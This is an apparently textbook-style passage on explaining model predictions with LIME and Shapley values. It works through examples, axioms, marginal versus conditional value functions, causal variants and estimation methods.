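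In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (September 2026), Telnoff, Boros and colleagues compared four ways to divide real images into regions for LIME. They trained a network to sort scanned documents into 16 types and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. Quickshift, the LIME software's default, and SLIC both group pixels by colour and position. The other two methods used a plain grid and the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text.

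The table shows how well the rankings of regions agreed between repeated runs, the surrogate's R², and two checks on the ranking, insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from a blanked page and restores regions from most to least important, so a good ranking quickly raises the network's confidence and scores high. Deletion blanks regions in the same order, so a good ranking scores low.

| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
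|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, plus the background as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Text boxes did best on both insertion and deletion. Part of their lead may come from leaving the background unchanged, because adding it as a single extra region cut the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18. Explanations from the plain grid agreed best between runs even though the grid ignores the content of the page, probably because it has only 16 regions. Telnoff and colleagues varied the number of samples from 100 to 8,000 and found that agreement rose fastest with few regions. When they combined text boxes with a much finer grid, agreement fell below SLIC's.

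The choice of regions also affected whether the explanations exposed a known flaw. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their type, and networks learn to rely on the codes instead of the content. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents and found that, with text boxes, the code was the most important region in 15. With SLIC patches, the code ranked in the top five in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. They attribute this to patches that merge the small code with its surroundings. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, because it covers only documents where the code ranked first with text boxes. Still, an engineer who used SLIC could easily have missed the flaw in those ten documents.

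### A test with known answers

We usually can't tell whether an explanation has found the right features, because we don't know which ones the model used. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem in 2016 by explaining models that people can read directly. They trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions, which are linear classifiers with few non-zero weights, to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs. Each model used at most ten words for any one review. They then used LIME, with 15,000 samples, to pick ten words for each review, and counted how many of the words the model had used were among them.

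LIME found over 90% of the important words on average for both types of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler method, which repeatedly removes the word that contributes most, did much worse on the decision trees because removing one word often doesn't change a tree's prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko found the same weakness in methods that vary one feature at a time. LIME benefits from removing many words at once.

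The test conditions favoured LIME. Each model's input was a bag of words, a record of which words occur in a review regardless of their order, so LIME's features matched the inputs exactly. Each explanation listed ten words, which was also the most a model could use. If a model used only four words for a review, LIME could list six irrelevant ones without lowering its score. The test didn't check the size or sign of LIME's weights. It is good evidence that LIME can find the few words a simple text model relies on, but weak evidence about large networks.

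### What LIME cannot express

A LIME explanation can only use the features someone has chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels photographs as retro if they have a sepia tone. If the features are patches of the image, they can't explain this label, because the tone belongs to the whole image. When LIME blanks one patch, the rest are still sepia, and by default it fills the gap with the patch's average colour, which is sepia too, so the prediction might not change.

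The choice of filling also causes problems in ordinary images. A patch of nearly uniform colour looks almost the same after LIME replaces it with its average colour, so it can get a weight near zero even if the model depends on it. Garreau and Mardaoui note that the software also accepts a fixed replacement colour, such as black, but then patches that are already dark have the same problem.

LIME has a similar gap with text. Its samples contain only words from the original document, so it cannot show that a prediction depended on the absence of some other word.

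A linear surrogate also cannot represent an interaction, such as the one between dose and marker. LIME's objective allows a small decision tree, which could split on the marker, but the user would have to suspect an interaction before choosing a tree.

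## Calculating Shapley values for one prediction

Unlike a linear LIME surrogate, Shapley values count the interaction between dose and marker, but they divide it between the two features.

### Features as players

In game theory, a cooperative game has a value function, written v, that gives how much each possible group of players, called a coalition, could earn by working together. The empty coalition earns nothing. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described his solution as a measure of how much a player can expect to add to a coalition formed at random.

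To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players and the gap between the prediction and the average prediction as the payout. A coalition is a set of features whose values we know. The coalition's value is the average prediction given those feature values, minus the overall average prediction. In the dose model the features are independent, so we can fix the known features and average the predictions over all possible values of the others. When features depend on each other, there is more than one way to define this average.

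Patient A has age 0.5, dose 0.6 and marker 0.4. The prediction is 3.1 and the overall average is 0, so the eight coalitions have these values:

| Known features | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Age | 0.1 |
| Dose | 0 |
| Marker | 0 |
| Age and dose | 0.1 |
| Age and marker | 0.1 |
| Dose and marker | 3 |
| All three | 3.1 |

Knowing only the dose or only the marker does not change the expected prediction. If we know only that the dose is 0.6, the dose terms equal 3 if the marker is at least 0 and −3 if it is below 0. Both cases are equally likely, so the dose terms average 0. If we know only the marker, the dose could be anything from −1 to 1, and the dose terms again average 0. Once we know both, the expected prediction is 3.

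### Adding the features in every order

We can now start from nothing and add the features one at a time, recording how much the value rises at each step. Three features can arrive in six orders:

| Order | Age adds | Dose adds | Marker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, dose, marker | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
| Age, marker, dose | 0.1 | 3 | 0 |
| Dose, age, marker | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
| Dose, marker, age | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
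| Marker, age, dose | 0.1 | 3 | 0 |
| Marker, dose, age | 0.1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.1** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

The averages are the Shapley values. Whichever of dose and marker is added second is credited with all 3 points, and each is added second in half the orders.

The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For feature i out of n features, it is:

φᵢ = sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

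Here |S| is the number of features in S, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. The first bracket is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in S come before i. Out of n! possible orders, |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! meet this condition, because the features before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after it in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. The second bracket is the value i adds to S.

For dose, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for age, 1/6 for marker, and 1/3 for age and marker together. Dose adds 0, 0, 3 and 3 to these coalitions, so its value is 3/6 + 3/3 = 1.5.

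The formula requires the value of every coalition, and each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. Three features have 8 coalitions and 30 have over a billion, so most software estimates the Shapley values or exploits the model's structure.

### Shares are not slopes

Patient A's dose has a Shapley value of 1.5, while its ICE curve has a slope of 5 and LIME gives the dose a weight of 5 in a close neighbourhood. All three numbers are correct, but only the Shapley value is a share of the gap between Patient A's prediction and the average prediction. Dividing 1.5 by the dose of 0.6 gives 2.5 points per unit, which is half the true slope.

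The half comes from averaging over the orders in which the features arrive. If dose arrives last, we already know Patient A's age and marker, so dose adds the prediction minus the average height of Patient A's dose curve, which is 3.1 − 0.1 = 3. If dose arrives first, we know nothing else about the patient, so dose adds the height of the partial dependence curve at 0.6 minus the overall average, which is 0 because the curve is flat. A Shapley value therefore combines information from the ICE curve and the partial dependence plot, along with averages over some of the other features.

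LIME and Shapley values differ most on the marker, to which LIME gives no weight in the close neighbourhood. The Shapley calculation compares Patient A with all patients, including the half with a marker below 0, so it gives the marker as much weight as dose.

### Four axioms with one solution

Averaging over orders might seem arbitrary. The usual defence is that no other rule satisfies the following four axioms, where N is the set of all features:

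| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the whole payout | φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N) |
| Symmetry | Two features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ |
| Null player | A feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0 | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φᵢ = 0 |
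| Linearity | The shares of a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of their shares | φᵢ(αv + βw) = αφᵢ(v) + βφᵢ(w) |

Shapley's 1953 paper has three axioms because it treats the null-player condition as part of efficiency.

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, consider a simpler rule that gives each player the average value of the coalitions it belongs to. This rule fails for Patient A because its values, 0.85 for age and 1.55 each for dose and marker, add up to 3.95 instead of 3.1. It also gives age 0.85 although age never adds more than 0.1.

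The argument that only one rule satisfies the axioms starts with a simple kind of game. A coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of a fixed group of features, and 0 otherwise. Features outside the group never add anything, so they get 0 by the null-player axiom. The members of the group are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to 1. In a group of two, each member gets 1/2.

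Any game can be written as a weighted sum of these simple games in exactly one way. The weight for each group is its value minus the weights of all the smaller groups inside it. For Patient A, the only nonzero weights are 0.1 for age alone and 3 for dose and marker together. By linearity, we can divide each part separately and add the results, so age gets 0.1, and dose and marker get 1.5 each. The same steps determine the division for any other game, so only one rule satisfies the axioms.

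### The version in SHAP

Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with three differently named properties. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency: the average prediction plus all the Shapley values equals the prediction. Missingness means that a feature missing from the original input gets 0, so this property has no effect when every cell in the table is filled in. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's value must not fall.

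*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) introduced consistency under the name strong monotonicity. Young proved that efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity uniquely determine the Shapley value, without linearity. This is attractive because linearity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend as a matter of fairness.

Lundberg and Lee left out symmetry because they mistakenly believed that consistency implied it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives a counterexample that uses one fixed order of the features instead of averaging over all orders. This rule has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties. For Patient A, the order age, dose, marker gives values of 0.1, 0 and 3, so the marker gets the whole interaction.

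In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, Van Batenburg (2025) restores symmetry to the theorem and proves the corrected version. The thesis also corrects the weights in Lundberg and Lee's printed formula. In one example, the printed weights produce values that add up to 1 instead of 2. Sarpong and Commey still repeated the three-property claim in 2026.

Leaving out the symmetry axiom doesn't change the Shapley values, which satisfy it anyway, but the equal split depends on it. Dose and marker get 1.5 each because we have decided to treat them alike. Someone with a reason to put one before the other could reject symmetry and keep the other properties.

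### When the model is a sum

Age adds 0.1 in all six orders because it doesn't interact with anything. In a purely additive model, this is true of every feature. Such a model has the form:

prediction = g₁(feature 1) + g₂(feature 2) + … + gₙ(feature n)

If the features are independent, learning the value of one feature replaces the average of its own term with the actual value of that term and leaves the rest of the expected prediction alone. The change is the same whatever else we know, so:

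φᵢ = gᵢ(the case's value) − average of gᵢ

The partial dependence curve for the feature is gᵢ plus a constant. If we shift the curve so that its average over the data is 0, its height at the case's value is the Shapley value. For a linear model, the Shapley value is weight × (value − average value), as Lundberg and Lee note. Patient A's age has a Shapley value of 0.2 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.1.

A feature can have a negative Shapley value even when a small increase in that feature would raise the prediction. Suppose the age term were 0.6 × age² instead of 0.2 × age. The term would average 0.2 over all patients and equal 0.15 for Patient A, so age would have a Shapley value of 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05. A slightly higher age would still raise Patient A's prediction.

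For models that are not additive, *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) splits the prediction into an intercept, a main effect for each feature and an interaction term for each group of features. When absent features are averaged out, as they are here, a feature's Shapley value is its main effect plus half of each two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. The partial dependence plot shows only the intercept and the main effect, so it is flat for dose. The Shapley values for dose also include its interactions, so they fall on two lines when plotted against dose, with slopes of 2.5 and −2.5.

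### Reporting joint effects separately

A Shapley value combines a feature's main effect with its share of interactions, which can hide both. Hiabu and colleagues give the example of the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. For a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the main effect of x₁ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4. These cancel, so x₁ has a Shapley value of 0, even though raising x₁ by one unit would lower the prediction by 0.4.

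Hiabu and colleagues conclude that, when features are correlated, a local explanation is meaningful only if it specifies all the interactions. However, the same cancellation can happen without correlation. With independent features, x₁ would have a Shapley value of 0 whenever x₂ is −1. The value is still x₁'s correct share of the gap, but a reader needs the separate terms to understand why it is 0.

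Interaction indices give numbers to groups of features as well as to single ones. For a pair, the basic ingredient is how much the two features add together beyond what they add separately:

joint effect of i and j = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The joint effect of dose and marker is 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3 when we know nothing else, and 3.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 3 when we know age. The joint effect is 0 for the other two pairs. In general it depends on S, the set of other features we know, so an index averages it over coalitions.

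Gevaert and Saeys describe two indices that use the result differently. The Shapley interaction index leaves the ordinary Shapley values as they are and reports joint effects as extra information. The Shapley–Taylor index divides the gap among single features and groups, so that everything adds up. For Patient A, they give:

| | Age | Dose | Marker | Dose and marker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
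| Shapley values | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | not reported | 3.1 |
| With Shapley interaction index | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 6.1 |
| Shapley–Taylor index, up to pairs | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.1 |

Adding up that row is a mistake because the total of 6.1 counts the interaction twice. The last row describes the model most clearly, provided the reader doesn't stop at the zeros for dose and marker, but it doesn't show whether a higher dose would raise or lower the prediction.

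The main drawback is the length of the list. Ten features have 45 pairs, and 30 have 435. With ten features, reporting every possible group would take 1,023 numbers. Stopping at pairs keeps the list shorter, but the Shapley–Taylor index then divides any three-way interaction among the pairs, much as ordinary Shapley values divide a two-way interaction between single features.

The full list is sometimes manageable because the interactions in many models involve only a few features each. Hiabu and colleagues give the example of a model made of two decision trees, one using two features and the other using three others. Working through the trees separately takes 10 averages, compared with 31 for all five features at once. Their software does this for two kinds of tree-based model. They consider the full calculation infeasible for models that have many inputs and don't break down into such small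 parts.

### Whether an explanation needs fair shares

The uniqueness result assumes that the coalition values are already given, and the axioms don't determine how to calculate them from a model. Suppose we compare Patient A with Patient B alone instead of with all patients. They differ only in dose, so dose now gets the entire gap of 3 and the marker gets 0, even though the model, the formula and the axioms haven't changed. Sundararajan and Najmi say that the variety of possible value functions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is too strong, because the axioms still allow only one way to divide a given set of values. But the axioms alone cannot justify an attribution, and under some value functions even a feature that the model never uses can get a share.

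Uniqueness also depends on treating each feature as either present or absent. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that when features can take intermediate values, infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms, including integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path. If a model cubes the sum of two features with values of 5 and 1, its prediction is 216. With a comparison point of 0, Shapley values assign 170 to the first feature and 46 to the second, while integrated gradients assigns 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs. Further axioms can make either method the only one that qualifies, so the choice depends on which axioms one prefers.

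The shares also depend on how the data are arranged in columns. Suppose the direction of the dose effect depended on whether two independent blood measurements had the same sign, with positive and negative values equally likely. For a patient with a dose of 0.6 and two positive measurements, the interaction would still be worth 3, but three features would each get 1. If an engineer replaced the two measurements with one column recording whether their signs agree, every prediction would stay the same, but dose would get 1.5 instead of 1.

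Even the efficiency requirement can be dropped. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, gives every coalition equal weight instead of averaging over orders. It matches the Shapley values for Patient A, but it would give each feature in the three-way interaction 0.75 points, leaving 0.75 of the 3 points unassigned. This shortfall is a serious fault when dividing money, but it matters less to an engineer who only wants to know which features to investigate.

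Gevaert and Saeys point to a deeper difference between paying players and explaining a model. Players' joint earnings have to be divided among individuals, because it would make no sense to pay two players individually and then pay them again as a pair. An explanation doesn't have to divide a joint effect, because it can give dose and marker a joint contribution of 3 points.

Lundberg and Lee found that Shapley values match people's sense of how to share credit. They asked 52 people to divide $5 among three men who had won it because their best score was 5. The men had scored 5, 4 and 0, for which the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Another 30 people divided a sickness score between fever and cough. The score was 2 with both symptoms, 5 with only one and 0 with neither. In both cases, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested.

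But in these tasks people had to assign credit, which is the problem Shapley values were designed to solve. The tasks didn't test whether people could use the shares to predict what the model would do. With no symptoms as the comparison point, fever and cough each get a Shapley value of 1. Curing the cough would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5, but someone who saw the cough's value of 1 might expect the score to fall.

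## Choosing what it means for a feature to be absent

The Shapley formula needs a value for every coalition, but most models cannot make a prediction with a feature missing. A model that takes age, dose and marker needs all three numbers, so something has to stand in for the absent ones. The axioms do not specify what to use, and the choice can change an explanation completely.

### Three rules

In the table, f is the model, x is the case we want to explain and S is a coalition. The model always receives a full input, which combines x's values for the features in S with stand-in values for the rest.

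| Rule | Stand-in values come from | Value of coalition S |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | one fixed case b | f(x for S, b for the rest) − f(b) |
| Marginal | background cases r, whatever x's known values are | average over all r of f(x for S, r for the rest) − average of f(r) |
| Conditional | only those cases r that match x on the features in S | average over matching r of f(x for S, r for the rest) − average of f over all cases |

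Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational".

The earlier comparison of Patient A with Patient B alone used the baseline rule. This rule is simple, but a small change to the baseline can greatly change how the points are divided among the features. An obvious baseline for Patient A is the average patient, whose age, dose and marker are all 0. With this baseline, dose gets 3 of Patient A's 3.1 points and the marker gets 0. If we lower the baseline's marker to −0.01, dose gets 0 and the marker gets 3, even though the model predicts 0 for both baselines.

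The marginal rule averages out such accidents. Sundararajan and Najmi describe marginal Shapley values as baseline values averaged over many baselines. Half of patients have a marker below 0, so dose and marker get 1.5 each, as before. The conditional rule gives the same values because the features in the dose model are independent.

### When features are correlated

Suppose a model takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. Both inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Both equal 1 in the case we want to explain.

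| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when we know x₂ alone. The marginal rule then draws x₁ from all cases, where it averages 0. The conditional rule draws x₁ from cases where x₂ is 1, and there it averages 0.8. Averaging over the two possible orders gives these Shapley values:

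- Marginal: x₁ gets ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1, and x₂ gets 0.
- Conditional: x₁ gets ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0.8) = 0.6, and x₂ gets ½ × (0.8 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.4.

The conditional rule therefore gives 0.4 to a feature that the model never uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain that this doesn't violate the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to the coalition values, not to the model. Learning x₂ raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.8, so x₂ is not a null player.

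A different weakness of the marginal rule is that it feeds the model unrealistic inputs. About 16% of all cases have x₁ below −1, and the rule combines these values with x₂ = 1. Among cases where x₂ really is 1, only about 0.1% have an x₁ that low. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where the rule can produce a husband who has never married. Such inputs do no harm when the model just outputs x₁, but a flexible model may output anything for them, as it may when an ICE curve runs through a region with no data.

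Conditional and marginal values differ most clearly when two columns are identical. One model could use only the first column, another only the second, and a third the average of the two. All three make the same prediction for every real case, and conditional values split the credit equally between the columns in all three. Marginal values differ from model to model because they depend on which column the model uses.

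### Explaining the model or the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule. To make the calculation practical, they sampled the absent features as if those features were independent of the known ones, which amounts to using the marginal rule.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treated this shortcut as an error to fix. They simulated data for a linear model with three features and compared SHAP's estimates with exact conditional values. The shortcut did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. But they took the conditional values as the truth, so the comparison is not evidence that those are the right values to compute.

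Janzing and colleagues argue instead that the shortcut is right and the definition is wrong. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. A change in someone's education may change their income, but changing the entry for education leaves the entry for income as it was. To learn how the inputs cause the output, we should therefore fix some entries and draw the others from their usual distribution, which is the marginal rule. This argument requires no knowledge of how the real features affect each other.

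Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available features, but conditional Shapley values also attributed part of its predictions to the other seven. They worry that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model relies on a feature its developers had agreed not to use.

Conditional Shapley values can also lead to the opposite mistake, by giving credit to a feature the model ignores. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagine a moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman. Men make up 90% of the applicants, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, conditional values give sex and lifting ability 0.05 each, so the model appears to rely on both equally even though it uses only sex.

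Yet an auditor sometimes needs to see credit for a feature the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left out body mass index, but it still received a share of the credit under conditional Shapley values because it correlates with the features in the model. Similarly, a lender might remove a sensitive feature while other columns still act as proxies for it. The removed feature's marginal Shapley value would be 0, which could look reassuring. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that checking the correlations directly would also reveal such proxies.

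"True to the Model or True to the Data?" concludes that neither rule is better in general. It describes the marginal rule as "true to the model" and the conditional rule as "true to the data", and supports this with an experiment for each.

For the marginal rule, researchers trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each rule, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average for all applicants. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in output from replacing that feature with its average.

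The experiment supporting the conditional rule is more informative. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a lasso model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Marginal values are zero for any causal gene the model leaves out. Conditional values spread the credit across the correlated group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 causal genes than ranking by marginal values.

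However, an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated features, did about as well with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Even when the question is about the data, switching to a model like this may be easier than computing conditional values.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. It cites Aas and colleagues for the marginal rule, even though they argue against it. Readers of a published Shapley value should check which rule produced it.

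### An objection to both rules

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice a "catch-22" because each rule avoids the other's problem but introduces its own.

They object to the conditional rule mainly because its values depend on which columns we list. Take the model that outputs x₁ and add a third column, x₃, that is an exact copy of x₂. The model ignores both x₂ and x₃. x₁ now arrives first in a third of the orders instead of half, so its conditional value falls from 0.6 to 0.47, while x₂ and x₃ get 0.27 each. Together, the two unused columns get more than the only feature the model uses. With more copies, the value of x₁ would keep falling towards 0.2.

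Kumar and colleagues argue against the marginal rule with the example of a dataset in which one column is the product of two others. If the rule changes one of the three without the others, the model receives an input in which the product is wrong, and we learn little about real cases from its response. Kumar and colleagues also describe how a dishonest developer can exploit this with a model that discriminates in real cases but behaves differently on the unrealistic inputs that the method creates, so that the explanations look fair.

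They also argue that Shapley values can be uninformative when features are independent and the rules for absent features agree. If a model multiplies its features and each averages 0, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. For two features with values of 0.1 and 10, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

Chen and colleagues reply that having two rules is not a flaw if each suits a different purpose. This answers the objection that the values are ambiguous, but practical problems remain. The marginal rule can still produce unrealistic inputs, and using the conditional rule still requires deciding which columns to include. The objection about products is weaker. Dividing a joint effect equally is reasonable, and it misleads only readers who expect the shares to show how sensitive the prediction is to each feature.

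### Adding causal knowledge

Some researchers think the conditional rule goes wrong because it treats causes and effects alike. Frye and colleagues propose asymmetric Shapley values, which keep the conditional rule but count only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁, only the order x₂ then x₁ counts, so x₂ gets 0.8 and x₁ gets the remaining 0.2. Asymmetric Shapley values give up the symmetry axiom but keep the other three.

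*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps all the orders and changes the value function instead. It averages over the values that the absent features would take if someone forced the known features to their observed values. Forcing a feature to a value can change its effects but not its causes. If x₁ causes x₂, forcing x₂ to be 1 leaves x₁ at its usual average of 0, so knowing x₂ adds nothing.

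The table gives the values for x₁ and x₂ under each assumption about the world.

| | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ causes x₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Something else causes both | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 |

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October and 6,241 for a day in December, both at about 13 °C. Marginal values explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal values also credited the season, which affects temperature, so they could reflect that 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

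The order of the features can also change which one appears to matter most. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value on average across people. When they put age, sex, race and native country before the other features, sex had the largest value, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

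Both methods can work with partial causal knowledge, but mistakes in that knowledge can distort the results. Heskes and colleagues describe a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a Shapley value of ¼. If someone declares that the first input comes before the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½, even though neither input affects the other, while the causal values stay at ¼. Work on causal variants continues with *cc-Shapley* (2026). According to its subtitle, measuring the importance of several features "needs causal context".

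### Changing the background data changes the question

The choice of comparison cases can matter as much as the choice of rule. Suppose a bank scores applicants by income minus twice their debt, both in thousands of dollars. It refuses someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 20, whose score is 0. As before, each feature's contribution in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and its average in the background data.

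| Compared with | Average income | Average debt | Income gets | Debt gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 12 | 0 | −16 |
| Accepted applicants | 55 | 10 | −15 | −20 |

Debt explains the whole shortfall when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but income explains 15 of the 35 missing points when the comparison is with accepted applicants. Both explanations are correct, but a refused applicant probably wants to know what separates them from the people who got a loan. Merrick and Taly recommend stating the comparison first and then choosing background data to match it. Kumar and colleagues note that the default comparison, the average prediction, may not correspond to any real case.

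The moving company example shows how much room this leaves for manipulation. With all applicants as background data, being male gets only 0.1, because 90% of them are men, so the average score is already 0.9. With equal numbers of men and women, it gets 0.5. With only women it gets 1, and with only men it gets 0, even though the model uses no other feature.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving a rejected loan applicant a baseline that matches them on features they cannot change, such as age. Those features then get an attribution of 0, and the explanation focuses on what the applicant could do differently. But this baseline would also hide age discrimination, so an explanation meant to help the applicant act should not also be used as evidence that the model is fair.

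### Estimating conditional values

The marginal rule needs only a sample of background cases. The conditional rule needs the average prediction given each set of known values, and the obvious way to estimate it is to average over real cases that match those values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails when every value in the data is unique. Each case then matches only itself, so the first feature added gets the whole gap between the case's prediction and the average prediction. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature an equal share. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this.

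Aas and colleagues offer several alternatives. One is to assume that the features follow a joint normal distribution. With one known feature, the expected value of an absent one is then:

expected x₁ = average of x₁ + (covariance of x₁ and x₂ ÷ variance of x₂) × (x₂ − average of x₂)

For the example above, this gives 0 + 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.8. Another option is to use real cases but give more weight to those that resemble x on the known features, much as LIME weights its samples. This works well with up to about three known features. With more than that, close matches become scarce and assuming a normal distribution works better.

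Another option is to train a second model to predict the first model's output from the known features alone, without estimating the distribution. If the training minimises squared error, the best possible prediction is the conditional average. Training a separate model for each coalition requires 1,022 models for ten features. A single model can cover all coalitions, but it is usually less accurate.

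In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) recommend assuming a particular distribution only when we know it almost exactly. Otherwise, they suggest either a generative model, which learns to produce realistic values for the absent features, or a regression model similar in form to the model we want to explain.

Tabular foundation models have made the regression approach much faster. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) used TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It takes a table of examples as part of its input and predicts without further training, so it can handle one coalition after another.

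They tested TabPFN on five real datasets with 7 to 14 features. True Shapley values are unknown for real data, so they measured how far each coalition's estimated value was from the model's actual prediction. Even perfect estimates would leave some error on this measure. TabPFN had the lowest error on three of the datasets. On one of these, the abalone shellfish dataset, its error was about 3% lower than that of the best earlier method. The calculation took about 4 minutes on a graphics processor, while the earlier method took about 12 hours on an ordinary processor.

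The other two datasets had tree-based models, whose predictions change in steps, and tree-based regression did better there. Olsen and Christensen call TabPFN only slightly worse, which is fair for the census data but understates the gap on the wine data. TabPFN's error on wine ranged from 0.129 to 0.145, compared with 0.071 for a random forest and 0.145 for ignoring the correlations.

### Choosing in practice

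For debugging a model or explaining a decision, the marginal rule is usually the better starting point. It never gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use, and Chen and colleagues consider it the best choice for most uses of explainable AI. It is less reliable when the features are strongly correlated and the model is flexible, because many of the inputs it produces will then be unrealistic.

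The conditional rule suits questions about which measurements carry information, including whether other columns can stand in for a removed one. It also keeps the model's inputs realistic if the estimates are good. Anyone who uses it should report how they estimated the values and which columns they included. Causal variants suit someone who can defend a causal order and wants to count indirect effects. A baseline works best when there is a natural comparison, such as the same patient on the standard dose.

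Sometimes we can avoid the choice by treating correlated features as one. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, x₁ and x₂ together get 1 under both rules. More generally, the two rules agree if we can sort all the features into groups that are independent of one another and treat each group as a single feature. Aas and colleagues similarly propose reporting totals for groups of dependent features. But the explanation then no longer shows which feature in a group the model uses, and an auditor who suspects discrimination may need to know that.

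## Estimating Shapley values when there are many features

With many features, calculating the value of every coalition takes too long. Three features have 8 coalitions, but 20 have about a million and 1,000 have about 10³⁰¹. A computer that evaluates a million coalitions per second would take about one second for 20 features and about 36 years for 50. Under the marginal rule with 100 background cases, evaluating each coalition also requires 100 predictions.

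### Which models allow an exact answer

Some models have enough structure to let us compute Shapley values without the long sum. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when features are independent, computing a model's Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing its average prediction. Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average. The paper also shows how to recover the Shapley values from average predictions under a series of altered feature distributions.

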